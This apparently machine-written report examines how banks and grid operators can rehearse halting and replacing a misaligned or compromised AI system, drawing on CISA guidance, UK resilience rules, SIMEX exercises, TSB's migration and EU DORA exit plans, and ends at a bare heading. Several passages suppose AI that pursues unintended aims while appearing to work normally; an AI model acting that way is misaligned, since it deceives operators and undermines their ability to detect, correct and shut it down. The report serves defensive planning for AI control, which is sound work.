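# Rehearsing the emergency shutdown and replacement of an AI system in critical infrastructure

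## What removing and replacing an AI system involves, and how to judge a drill

Critical infrastructure means the services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, payments and communications. Many organisations that run these services now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work, and some may one day have to remove an AI system quickly. The system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend, or compromised, meaning that an outsider has altered or taken over its behaviour, data or access. Besides switching the system off, the operator has to keep power flowing or payments clearing while it is off, and arrange for something else to take over its work permanently.

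Banks and grid operators already rehearse other emergencies, and a few organisations have had to do without an AI model, in the two forced removals of Anthropic's Claude in 2026. How much a rehearsal proves depends on how closely it resembles a real removal. To judge that, it helps to know where the AI is in the system, what steps are needed to remove it, and in what order.

### Where AI sits in banks and power systems

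In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in while something is going wrong. They want safeguards built now, before reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They also point out that AI itself depends on power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator whose AI runs in a distant data centre could lose it during a blackout it was supposed to help with.

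How hard an AI system is to remove depends a good deal on whether it advises or acts. An advising system gives a person a forecast, a score or a recommendation, and the person decides. An acting system issues the instruction itself, for example to block a payment or change a machine's setting.

Banking has better data on the use of AI agents, which are programs that can take actions as well as produce answers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news account of the survey, reports the results for those 105. It says 80% had deployed agents, and 80% used them to support human decisions. Agents carried out actions within predefined rules in 46% of firms,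 needed human approval for certain actions in 22%, and had broad autonomy in 2%. No more than 9% of firms let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expected to do so within the coming year.

The 46% is a more useful measure than the 2% of how many firms have a removal problem, because halting an agent leaves work undone even if it acts only within fixed rules. Large firms have held back most in trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. Fraud detection has moved closer to the live service. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts it at 58%, the highest of any risk and compliance use, followed by credit risk modelling at 54%. *Agents of Change* (2026), from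 the British technology trade body techUK, describes agents that detect fraud in real time in live contact centres and stresses that these are production systems, not pilots.

For power and other industrial services, the best guide is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes. The guide sorts AI uses by how close they are to the machinery. At the closest level, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that balance load or detect anomalies locally. One level up, models read data from the supervisory control system and alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble. Higher still,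 models predict when a machine will need maintenance or recommend actions to operators, while large language models are mostly used in the business offices. Suppliers also build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency. The guide lists both established and potential uses and names no utility, so it shows where AI can be used but not how common each use is.

Most of the AI uses in the catalogue are advisory. CISA wants to keep it that way where possible. It tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Pendleton and colleagues write that a failed model at a bank might produce an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility might cut off power or water. This is true of a fraud model that can only raise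 alerts, but it seems to understate the risk at banks, because a faulty model that can block payments could stop a great many customers from paying for anything.

### The six steps of a removal

Somebody first has to detect that the system has gone wrong. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their operational systems. Lee runs Dragos, a company that provides this kind of security, and so has a commercial interest in the claim, but the Bank of England's survey is consistent with it. Only around half of the firms in the full survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, by DIGIT's account. Outside suppliers make the problem worse. 凤凰网 reports that just 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and that 81%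 relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

Next, someone with the authority to remove the system has to decide to do it. CISA advises operators to set thresholds in advance for defaulting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Such thresholds work for a system that is visibly getting worse. A compromised system whose outputs still look good would never cross them, so people would have to weigh incomplete evidence against the certain disruption of removing it.

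Halting the AI means stopping it from acting, by any technical route. This can be done at several levels, from one feature on one device to the developer's servers, and the operator does not control all of them. CISA therefore wants operators to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be disabled, and to keep control over disabling them. It also suggests asking whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud.

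Once the AI has stopped, a temporary fallback has to keep the service running, whether through manual work, older software or an earlier model. CISA recommends that every process that uses AI have a failsafe that reverts to "traditional automation or manual", and that the operator's safety and incident plans cover how to bypass or replace the AI. But the manual option may not be available, because CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. To address this, CISA recommends training and clear operating procedures. It does not ask operators to rehearse a removal, and all of its guidance is voluntary. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, describes a slower loss of skills. If employers assume that permanent automation is imminent, training and career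 pipelines could collapse and leave too few people for essential work.

Once the fallback is running, staff can restore a known-good state, which is a copy of data and settings from before the system went wrong. CISA recommends keeping one. The hard part is working out when the trouble began. Without that date, staff can't tell which backup is old enough to trust, and the older the backup they restore, the more genuine work they lose.

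Permanent replacement is the last step and will usually take the longest. CISA advises testing a new AI system on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems, before using it in live operations. Finding a substitute may also be slow. In the Bank of England survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, and three providers accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. If a widely used model developed a fault, many firms could be seeking an alternative from the same few suppliers at the same time.

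### Why a fast halt is not enough

Each of these steps mostly waits for the one before it, so the time a removal takes is roughly their sum:

total time = detect + decide + halt + fall back + restore + replace

Suppose an AI system that balances load on a local electricity network starts to misbehave, and the control room takes six hours to notice and 45 minutes to decide to halt it. The halt takes one minute, and engineers then need two hours to get manual control working. The network is back under trusted control after 8 hours and 46 minutes, with restoration and replacement still to come. Cutting the halt from a minute to a second would shorten that total by about 0.2%.

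The total also combines two different kinds of damage. For the first 6 hours and 46 minutes, the AI is still acting, and any harm comes from what it does. For the next two hours, nothing is balancing the network, and the harm comes from the gap in service. A quicker halt shortens the first period slightly, but the second starts sooner and lasts just as long. Halting an acting system before the fallback is ready can cause the outage that the operator was trying to prevent.

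A well-prepared operator gains most by overlapping steps. If the control room calls the engineers in when it starts deliberating, they are 46 minutes into their two hours by the time the AI stops, and the gap shrinks to 74 minutes. A drill can test whether people do this under pressure.

### Failed, misaligned and compromised systems

Most continuity plans assume that a system has crashed or become inaccurate. In those cases, its earlier work is usually sound, last night's backup is usable, and the system can go back into service once someone has fixed the fault. None of this is safe to assume about a misaligned or compromised system, which may have been working against its operator for some time while appearing to work normally.

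CISA's guidance includes a fictional example that illustrates the difference, an AI system that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. If the system crashes, the plant loses its forecasts and goes back to scheduled inspections. If an attacker has been controlling it, the plant needs to recheck every generator it recently passed as healthy and every maintenance decision based on its advice, even though the system only advises.

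An AI system may hold passwords, connections to other software and permission to change records, and stopping the model does not cancel any of them. Two of CISA's general security recommendations would also help a great deal with a shutdown. One is to log the AI's activity under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can trace what it did. The other is to push data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the control network, which leaves less access to revoke afterwards.

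Restoration differs depending on whether the AI system was compromised or misaligned. If an outsider tampered with the model, operators may be able to reinstall a clean earlier copy. If the model's own aims are the problem, reinstalling it brings the problem back, and an earlier model from the same developer may share the flaw. Operators can then restore the data and settings around the AI to a known-good state, but not the AI itself, and they may have to rely on the fallback until a different replacement is ready.

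### Three kinds of exercise

The standard vocabulary for rehearsals comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) sets out the main types. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario to people in a room, and they say what they would do without touching any system. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real duties in a simulated environment.

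The institute's guide reserves the word "test" for a check, with quantifiable measures, that a system or component works in its operating environment. Its examples include cutting the power to a machine and timing whether a chain of emergency phone calls finishes within a set limit. Grance and colleagues want a test to run as close to real operations as possible, on the systems in daily use if feasible. For removing an AI system, a live test means a rehearsal on the working system, with real load or real customers.

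A tabletop exercise is cheap and good at exposing confusion, such as two managers who each believe the other can order the halt, but it cannot reveal that the old software no longer starts. A functional exercise might, if the simulated environment includes the old software in its actual condition. Only a live test shows whether the fallback can handle a full day's work, but live tests put the service at risk, which is a good reason to run few of them. The guide is also limited for this purpose because Grance and colleagues wrote it for exercises within a single organisation, while removing a supplier's AI involves at least two.

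### Five questions to ask of a drill

An exercise's name is a poor guide to how demanding it was, since organisers can make a functional exercise very hard or a live test very easy. Five questions give a better indication.

1. Did the real system stop? If it kept running in the background, the drill did not test the halt, and staff may have leaned on the system without noticing. Hidden dependencies, such as another program that quietly reads the AI's output, tend to show up only when that output ceases.
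2. Did the substitute carry real load? A fallback that handles twenty sample cases has shown that it exists. Whether it can handle an ordinary Monday is a separate matter, above all when the fallback is people.
3. Was the timing a surprise? With a date in the diary, the best staff are on shift and the backups are fresh. Detection and decision, which may take up most of the total time, then drop out of the drill altogether.
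4. Did participants lose the tools that a real event would take away? If the AI is compromised, staff may have to do without the accounts, logs and messaging systems it could reach. They may also lose the supplier's help desk, or a second AI system built on the same model.
5. Was there a measurable pass mark? Someone has to fix a number beforehand, such as the hours until the fallback carries the full load, and the drill has to be capable of missing it.

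A tabletop exercise doesn't stop the real system or carry real load. It can still do well on the other three criteria if the organisers call it without warning, forbid the use of certain tools and time the decisions. A live test almost always stops the real system but can do badly on all the other criteria, for instance when a bank switches over on a quiet Sunday announced months earlier.

The pass mark is the easiest of the five to arrange, but it is also easy to leave out. The fictional plant in CISA's generator example sets targets for adopting the AI (25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% higher equipment effectiveness) but none for how quickly it could operate without the AI.

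## UK bank rules: how long a service may be down, and how banks test it

Since 31 March 2022, UK banks have had to set limits on how long their services may be disrupted. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, explains its requirements in supervisory statement SS1/21. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and how markets are conducted, set out a closely matching framework in policy statement PS21/3. The rules apply whatever causes the loss of a service, so they need not mention AI to cover a loss caused by removing an AI system.

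### From a list of services to a time limit

A firm first lists its important business services. These are services it provides to people outside the firm, such as sending a payment, whose disruption could threaten the firm's soundness or, for some firms, the stability of the financial system. The FCA also includes services whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm. Internal functions such as payroll don't belong on the list in their own right, and by the same logic, neither does an AI model.

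The firm accounts for the model at the next stage, mapping, when it documents the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs. The PRA gives the example of a trade that cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it. The clearance is part of the service, so whatever the firm uses to produce it has to be resilient too. The same applies to a fraud model that must approve each payment before it leaves the bank.

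The board approves an impact tolerance for every service on the list, which is the most disruption the firm may allow and must include a length of time. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to become able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, a phrase the rules don't define with numbers. Firms pick their own scenarios, drawing on past incidents and near misses, and can make them harder by removing more resources or keeping resources unavailable for longer.

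The PRA accepts that some events are too extreme to plan for in this way, and that some firms would fail if power or telecommunications were unavailable. The loss of an AI model would be hard to put in that category after the two forced removals of Claude in 2026. The PRA also allows that rapid technological change may be a reason for missing a tolerance, because resilience takes time to improve, but that would be a weak excuse for a bank that chose how fast to adopt AI.

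### Setting a tolerance for payments

The PRA suggests that a bank assume a service is down for a certain time, judge the consequences, and try a longer time if they are not serious. A hypothetical bank might set its tolerance for outages in customer payments this way. A one-hour outage annoys customers. After eight hours on a payday, some customers have missed their rent or failed to complete a house purchase. The bank judges that harm intolerable, so it sets its tolerance for the FCA's purposes at eight hours. After 24 hours, the damage to its reputation threatens the bank itself, so it sets its tolerance for the PRA's purposes at 24 hours. The bank can concentrate on meeting the eight-hour limit if it can show that its testing took the PRA's aims into account.

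The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which oversees the financial system as a whole, also sets its own tolerance. The Bank's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* describes it as an expectation for how quickly firms should be able to make critical payments after an incident. The committee first set the limit in 2021 as the end of the day on which a payment was due, and revised the tolerance in March 2023.

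A time limit alone is a weak test for a bank that falls back on staff, because the bank can meet it while handling far fewer payments than normal. Suppose the hypothetical bank halts the AI that screens its payments for fraud, and from the second hour staff review payments by hand at 30% of the normal volume. The bank easily meets a tolerance that payments must not be unavailable for more than eight hours, since they stop for only one. But if the tolerance is that payments must not run below 80% of normal capacity for more than eight hours, the bank will fail unless it raises capacity to that level in time. The PRA tells firms to consider adding measures of volume or value, but requires only the time limit.

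### What a scenario test has to show

A test has to cover the whole chain of activities behind a service, and it should focus on recovery, since the tolerance is set on the assumption that prevention has failed. It should cover integrity as well as availability. Under SS1/21, a service that is running but has insufficient integrity is not within its tolerance. This is probably the most useful provision in the rules for dealing with a misaligned or compromised AI. If a bank's screening model has been letting an attacker's transfers through unnoticed, the bank can be outside its tolerance even though every payment went out on time.

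It is less clear when the eight hours begin in such a case. If they begin when the model goes wrong, they may be over before anyone notices. Counting from the halt would let the bank take a week to detect the problem and still pass.

The PRA also recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure the underlying data is reliable. It doesn't want a tolerance to force firms into inappropriate actions. A bank that halts a suspect model, refuses to restart it and exceeds its time limit may therefore have made the right decision.

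Firms can choose how to test, from paper-based assessments to simulations to tests on live systems. Scenario testing must not create a material risk of disruption. That restriction is reasonable, but it pushes firms towards the methods that reveal least about whether a fallback can handle a full day's work. The PRA expects important outsourcing contracts to require both the firm and the supplier to test their contingency plans. It also encourages firms to include in this testing their exit plans, which document how to leave a supplier without interrupting the service.

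### What supervisors have found

Each firm records its test results in a self-assessment for its board and supervisors, not for the public, so most of the public evidence on how well firms test comes from tests that the authorities run across many firms at once.

Two of these were cyber stress tests, which the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* summarises. In 2022, the Bank asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to model an incident that corrupted data. One lesson was that firms should prepare to soften the effects of a missed payment, for instance by giving customers credit, as well as looking for another way to make the payment. This would also help when an AI system is removed, because a bank that can't screen payments at full speed can still lend customers enough to get through the weekend.

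The 2024 test covered wholesale payments, the large transfers between financial institutions. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* describes three versions of the scenario: a suspected cyber attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. Participants modelled scenarios and responded to them well, but they did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance or how their own decisions could spread instability. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) adds that some wholesale payment services are so complex and bespoke that there may be no substitute to fall back on.

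Of the three versions, the one with a suspected attack is most like dealing with a misaligned AI, because the firms had to decide what to disconnect before they knew whether anything was wrong. But both tests were voluntary tabletop exercises. Participants supplied unusually good data and attended workshops to discuss what they would do.

CBEST, the authorities' programme of simulated attacks, is much closer to a live test. Hired testers imitate real attackers on live banking systems, usually with only a small group inside the firm knowing. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) says the aim is to assess protection, detection and response. The 2025 results showed persistent gaps in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, even though the banks had done years of resilience work. Banks have had much less time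 to develop plans for removing an AI, so those plans are unlikely to be in better shape.

### The SIMEX exercises

The authorities and the industry also run sector-wide simulations called SIMEX. The 2018 exercise involved 29 firms and market infrastructures. In its scenario, a long outage at a globally important bank turned into a severe cyber attack on the sector. One purpose of the exercise was to test whether the sector's response framework could coordinate everyone, according to Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019). The firms had acted on the recommendations of the previous exercise, but Markets Media reported that they could still coordinate better at an operational level.

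Later exercises were larger and more severe. Fifty regulated firms took part in a two-day exercise in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022). The Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a scenario in which an infrastructure failure would force the sector to shut down completely and restart. The October 2026 exercise dealt with disruption at a global cloud provider. The Bank is running a stress test on a matching scenario and plans to publish its findings in summer 2027.

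The published lessons are mostly about coordination, which would matter a great deal if many banks had to stop using the same AI model at once. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise*, its report on the 2018 exercise, makes recommendations for the sector as a whole and leaves each firm to deal with its own lessons privately. Outsiders can't learn from these reports whether any individual bank had a fallback that worked.

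A real outage also affected UK banks on 20 October 2026, when Google Cloud went down. Customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who reported problems (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's commentary based on press reports, attributes the outage to a power fault in a single London zone and notes that Revolut's app and cards were still partly degraded at 5pm. Neely contrasts Revolut with Monzo, which has built a completely separate backup bank for such an event. A standby like Monzo's is a promising model for an AI fallback, provided that it doesn't depend on the same AI.

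### TSB's failed replacement

The best British case of permanent replacement, the last step of a removal, is TSB's change of banking platform, which predates the rules. TSB had been running on systems owned by its former parent, Lloyds Banking Group. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted it on a new platform that Sabadell's technology company, Sabis, would build and operate. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved almost all of its 5.2 million customers to the new platform at once.

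The data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail as soon as it opened. The faults affected every branch, as well as telephone, online and mobile banking. Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their online accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December, more than seven months later. It paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the FCA fined it £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million.

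Before the main move, TSB practised transferring the data, and a group of staff used the new platform with their own accounts. But TSB did not adequately test the platform under the load of its whole customer base. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board hired to investigate, reported in 2019 that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that Sabis was not ready to run it. The performance tests had covered only one of the two data centres that were to share the work.

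Sabis had told TSB that it was ready. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly for not making sure that TSB obtained enough assurance from Sabis. The case is worrying given the finding that 81% of financial firms rely mainly on the supplier's assurances about third-party AI.

A bank replacing one AI model would have a much smaller job than TSB's, so TSB's seven months does not predict how long the bank would take. But TSB had more than two years to prepare, chose the date and had already postponed it once, and had an old system that was still working on the Friday. A bank with a compromised model would have none of these advantages. TSB also shows how quickly a bank can lose the option of returning to its old system. Once customers were making payments on the new platform, the old records were out of date, and TSB repaired the new system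 while people were using it.

### The argument over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to start AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

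Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the "wait and see" charge but agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI. The Bank was already adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and it was working with other countries' authorities to study whether AI trading agents might all move the same way in a crisis. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology.

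By November the Bank had decided to add a scenario about frontier AI, the most capable models, to its 2027 operational stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It had also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would handle several AI-related incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

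The committee has largely got the stress test it asked for, but it was worried about markets, whereas the Bank of England's operational work is mainly about attackers who use AI against banks. A bank could do well against such an attacker without switching off any of its own models. The Bank does seem aware that banks' own AI could also be a danger. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and says that developments in AI are making operational risk a more prominent threat to stability. The 2027 scenario, which Business Quarter describes as covering AI-related operational disruption, is broad enough to include the removal of an AI system if the Bank chooses to add it.

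The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. These are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, so regulators can directly oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. The Treasury named the first four in July, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. According to Tech Monitor, they must also run resilience tests. Some may also fall under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

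None of the four is a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, although Breeden confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider whose failure would endanger stability. Even then, the regime would be of limited help to a bank removing a misaligned model, because it is designed to keep a supplier's service running and the bank would need to manage without that service. The FCA says banks remain responsible for their own contingency planning.

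No UK test with a published account has removed an AI system from a bank. The SIMEX exercises simulated the loss of a bank, a piece of infrastructure and a cloud provider, the cyber stress tests simulated disruption to payments, and CBEST simulates attacks. Individual banks may have rehearsed removing an AI system in their own scenario testing, but the public has no way of knowing.

### The British tests against the five questions

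The main strength of the British system is that a bank can fail a test by exceeding a tolerance that it set in advance and its board approved. The weakness is that banks choose their own figures and can leave out volume. The sector-wide tests are looser still. The Bank of England calls its stress tests exploratory, and SIMEX produces no public results for individual firms.

Few if any of the published exercises stopped a real system or made a substitute carry real load. CBEST testers try to break into live systems, but they don't try to make the bank run without one. Among the cases here, a replacement or backup had to serve real customers only in the TSB migration and the Google outage, neither of which was a drill.

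CBEST tests surprise best, because the defenders usually don't know a test is under way. Participants in SIMEX and the stress tests get plenty of notice. A workshop scenario can suppose that a cloud provider has failed, but staff don't find out which of their own tools would stop working.

A bank could run a better test under the existing rules. It could switch off its fraud model for an hour on a quiet morning, for a small share of payments, with the older software ready to take over and the model ready to be switched back on. The risk to customers would be small, and the bank could compare a real measurement with its tolerance.

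## EU bank rules: planning and testing the exit from a technology supplier

Banks in the European Union follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers the technology behind a service and the companies that supply it in more detail than the UK rules do, which start from how long a service may be down. DORA requires banks to plan and test how they would leave an important supplier. The relevant articles don't mention AI, but banks buy many of their most important AI systems from outside, so removing one will often mean leaving a supplier.

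### Which AI models the rules cover

DORA applies to information and communication technology (ICT) services, which are ongoing digital and data services provided through a company's systems. An AI model that a bank accesses over the internet and pays for by use fits that definition. The strictest rules apply only when the service supports a "critical or important function", one whose disruption would materially impair the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law.

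Each bank decides which of its functions meet this standard. The financial lawyers Lalone and Watson (2026) warn in *Opening pan-DORA's box* that two banks may classify the same service differently. If a bank treats its AI as only a convenience for staff, DORA does not require an exit strategy for it. That judgment may be correct when the bank signs the contract but wrong two years later, once staff have stopped doing the work themselves. Banks must review their classifications at least once a year, which gives them a chance to notice such a change.

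### Continuity and switchover tests

Article 11 requires banks to test their continuity and recovery plans at least yearly and after any substantive change to the systems behind a critical function. All but the smallest firms must include cyber attacks and switchovers from their main systems to redundant capacity in these tests. Under a companion regulation, 2024/1774, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), the tests must cover suppliers' services, challenge the plans' assumptions, and check that critical functions can run for long enough and that normal working can resume. Where relevant, banks must consider a supplier's insolvency or failure and political risks in its home country.

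These are good requirements for an outage, but a switchover test can mislead a bank about its AI. The redundant capacity may be a second data centre running the same model. That keeps the bank operating if the first data centre floods, but it doesn't help if the model is misaligned, because the second copy is misaligned too.

Article 12, on backups, has a similar limitation. It requires a bank that restores data on its own systems to use equipment physically and logically separate from the source, and to check and reconcile the recovered data. Both precautions would help after a compromise. But the article also relies on recovery point objectives, which limit how much recent data a bank may lose. A limit of 15 minutes makes sense after a power cut, but if a model had been altering loan records for months, a backup that recent would contain the altered records.

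The most useful provision for the halt itself is in Article 9, which requires banks to design network connections that they can sever instantly to stop a problem spreading. A bank that has done this can cut off a supplier's model without the supplier's help, but it still has to deal with any instructions the model has already issued.

### The testing programme and simulated attacks

Articles 24 and 25 require a wider testing programme, with appropriate tests at least yearly on every system that supports a critical function. The testers must be independent, though they may be the bank's own employees. The many listed methods range from questionnaires and source code reviews to performance tests and end-to-end tests, which follow a process from start to finish. A bank could use a listed method by sending an AI supplier a questionnaire about its contingency plans or by processing a day's loan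 applications without the AI. A supervisor who objected to the questionnaire would have to argue that it was not "appropriate".

Article 26 is stricter and requires banks selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The test resembles the UK's CBEST and covers several or all of the bank's critical functions on live systems. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, must use outside testers. By March 2026 around 80 banking groups had been told they must conduct these tests, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), which summarises a seminar for officials and financial companies without naming the speakers.

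Suppliers of critical services must cooperate in the tests, and several banks that use the same supplier may share a single pooled test. This could work well for AI, because an attacker who took over a widely used model would threaten all its customers at once. Such a test could reveal how long a bank takes to notice that someone has hijacked its AI agent, and perhaps whether staff are willing to switch it off. It would not require the bank to manage without the agent afterwards. The bank agrees a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the authority attests that the test met the requirements.

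### Terminating, recovering and moving

A bank may be unable to move to another supplier even if it has the right to terminate its contract and has passed a recovery test with its current supplier.

Under Article 28(7), a bank must be able to terminate the contract if the supplier commits a significant breach, if monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service's performance, if the supplier has shown weaknesses in managing its ICT risks, or if the contract prevents effective supervision of the bank. Evidence of misalignment would probably count as a circumstance that could alter performance. Termination only settles what the two companies owe each other, so in an emergency the bank can stop sending work to the model immediately and resolve any payment dispute later.

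A recovery test with the same supplier shows that the service can be restored after a fault. Article 30 requires suppliers of critical services to have contingency plans and test them, which is useful if the supplier's servers fail. But a bank that has removed a misaligned model does not want the supplier to restore it.

For critical functions, Article 28(8) requires a bank to have an exit strategy. The bank must identify alternatives and plan how to transfer the service and its data to another supplier or to its own systems. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. The article also requires the bank to test its exit plans "sufficiently", but does not define that word.

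The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) goes further by calling, in Article 10, for a documented exit plan for each contract, with periodic reviews and tests. The plan must account for persistent interruptions, failed delivery and unexpected termination of the contract. It must be realistic and feasible, and its timetable must fit the contract's exit terms. Even so, a bank could probably comply by talking through the plan in a meeting, since neither regulation expressly requires it to move any work to the alternative supplier during a test.

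### When the notice period is too short

Suppose a bank uses a supplier's model to assess loan applications, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The bank would need 60 days to choose a new supplier and sign a contract, 90 days to connect and test the new model, and 60 days for a trial run alongside whatever is handling applications at the time. If the supplier gives notice on day 0 and stops on day 90, the replacement would be ready on day 210. That leaves a gap of 120 days, so the bank's exit plan does not meet the requirement for a compatible timetable.

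Article 30(3)(f) is meant to close gaps like this. It requires contracts for critical functions to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves to a replacement. The parties set its length. If they agree on 180 days from the end of the notice period, the old model remains available until day 270 and the bank has 60 days to spare.

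| Situation | Old model stops | Replacement ready | Days on the fallback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notice only | Day 90 | Day 210 | 120 |
| Notice and a 180-day transition period | Day 270 | Day 210 | 0 |
| Emergency halt | Day 0 | Day 210 | 210 |
| Emergency halt, with a second supplier already under contract, connected and tested | Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 |

The transition period removes the gap in an orderly exit but doesn't help in an emergency, because using it would mean still relying on a model the bank no longer trusts. Keeping a second supplier ready cuts the bank's time on the fallback by 150 days, but the bank has to pay for it every year and will probably never need it.

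### What banks and supervisors have found so far

Older contracts often had no exit strategy, according to Lalone and Watson, so banks had to reopen them. Some firms assigned whole teams to this for long periods, and many firms were not fully compliant when DORA took effect. Negotiations were especially hard with suppliers that supervisors had not designated as critical, because DORA does not bind those suppliers directly. Specialist AI developers are currently in this group.

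The incident data suggest that suppliers and system changes are both common sources of trouble. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that third parties caused a third of ICT failures in the first annual report under DORA. An official at the seminar that Eurofi summarised said 38% of the major incidents reported by banks were related to IT changes. Replacing an AI model is an IT change, and in an emergency the bank would make it in a hurry.

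There is much less evidence on whether exit plans work. The officials in Eurofi's summary discussed incidents, simulated attacks and dependence on suppliers outside the EU, but gave no results from tests of exit plans. A speaker from a large cloud company said that its open technologies support "credible exit strategies", including a move to another provider or back to the customer's own premises. That is easier to believe for ordinary software than for AI. A bank can move its own programs to another cloud, but if the developer does not release the model, the bank can take only its data, instructions and test cases. The new model may respond quite differently to the same instructions.

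A bank that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can keep running its own copy if the supplier fails. Having that copy does not help if the model itself is the problem.

### Objections about cost and substitutes

The financial industry's complaints are mostly about the work of complying with DORA. In October 2026 the EU's commissioner for financial services, Maria Luís Albuquerque, met firms and consumer groups to hear how the rules were working. The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reports calls to make them more practical day to day. Albuquerque called DORA essential but agreed that it must work well in practice. After feedback from the industry, supervisors have already reduced the data that banks must enter in their registers of supplier contracts.

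The lack of substitutes is harder to address. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that chief risk officers and regulators both see the concentration of technology suppliers as a barrier to resilience. Article 29 requires banks to consider, before they sign a contract, whether a supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already depend on it elsewhere, and to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. This is sensible, but a bank can do it conscientiously and still conclude that only two or three companies sell a good enough model.

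The European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) lists external dependencies among the main vulnerabilities of the EU financial system. In October 2026 the authority also issued guidelines to help large banks cope when a third party cannot continue to supply a critical service (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*). One public representative at the Eurofi seminar wanted planners to consider that the United States might use American technology for sanctions or retaliation, and called for European alternatives at every level. Building those alternatives would take years, so banks can't include them in their exit plans today.

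At the same seminar, a Danish official pointed out that DORA strengthens individual institutions but does not guarantee that critical services will continue across the sector. Exit plans have the same weakness if many banks name the same replacement supplier.

### Critical suppliers and the missing AI developers

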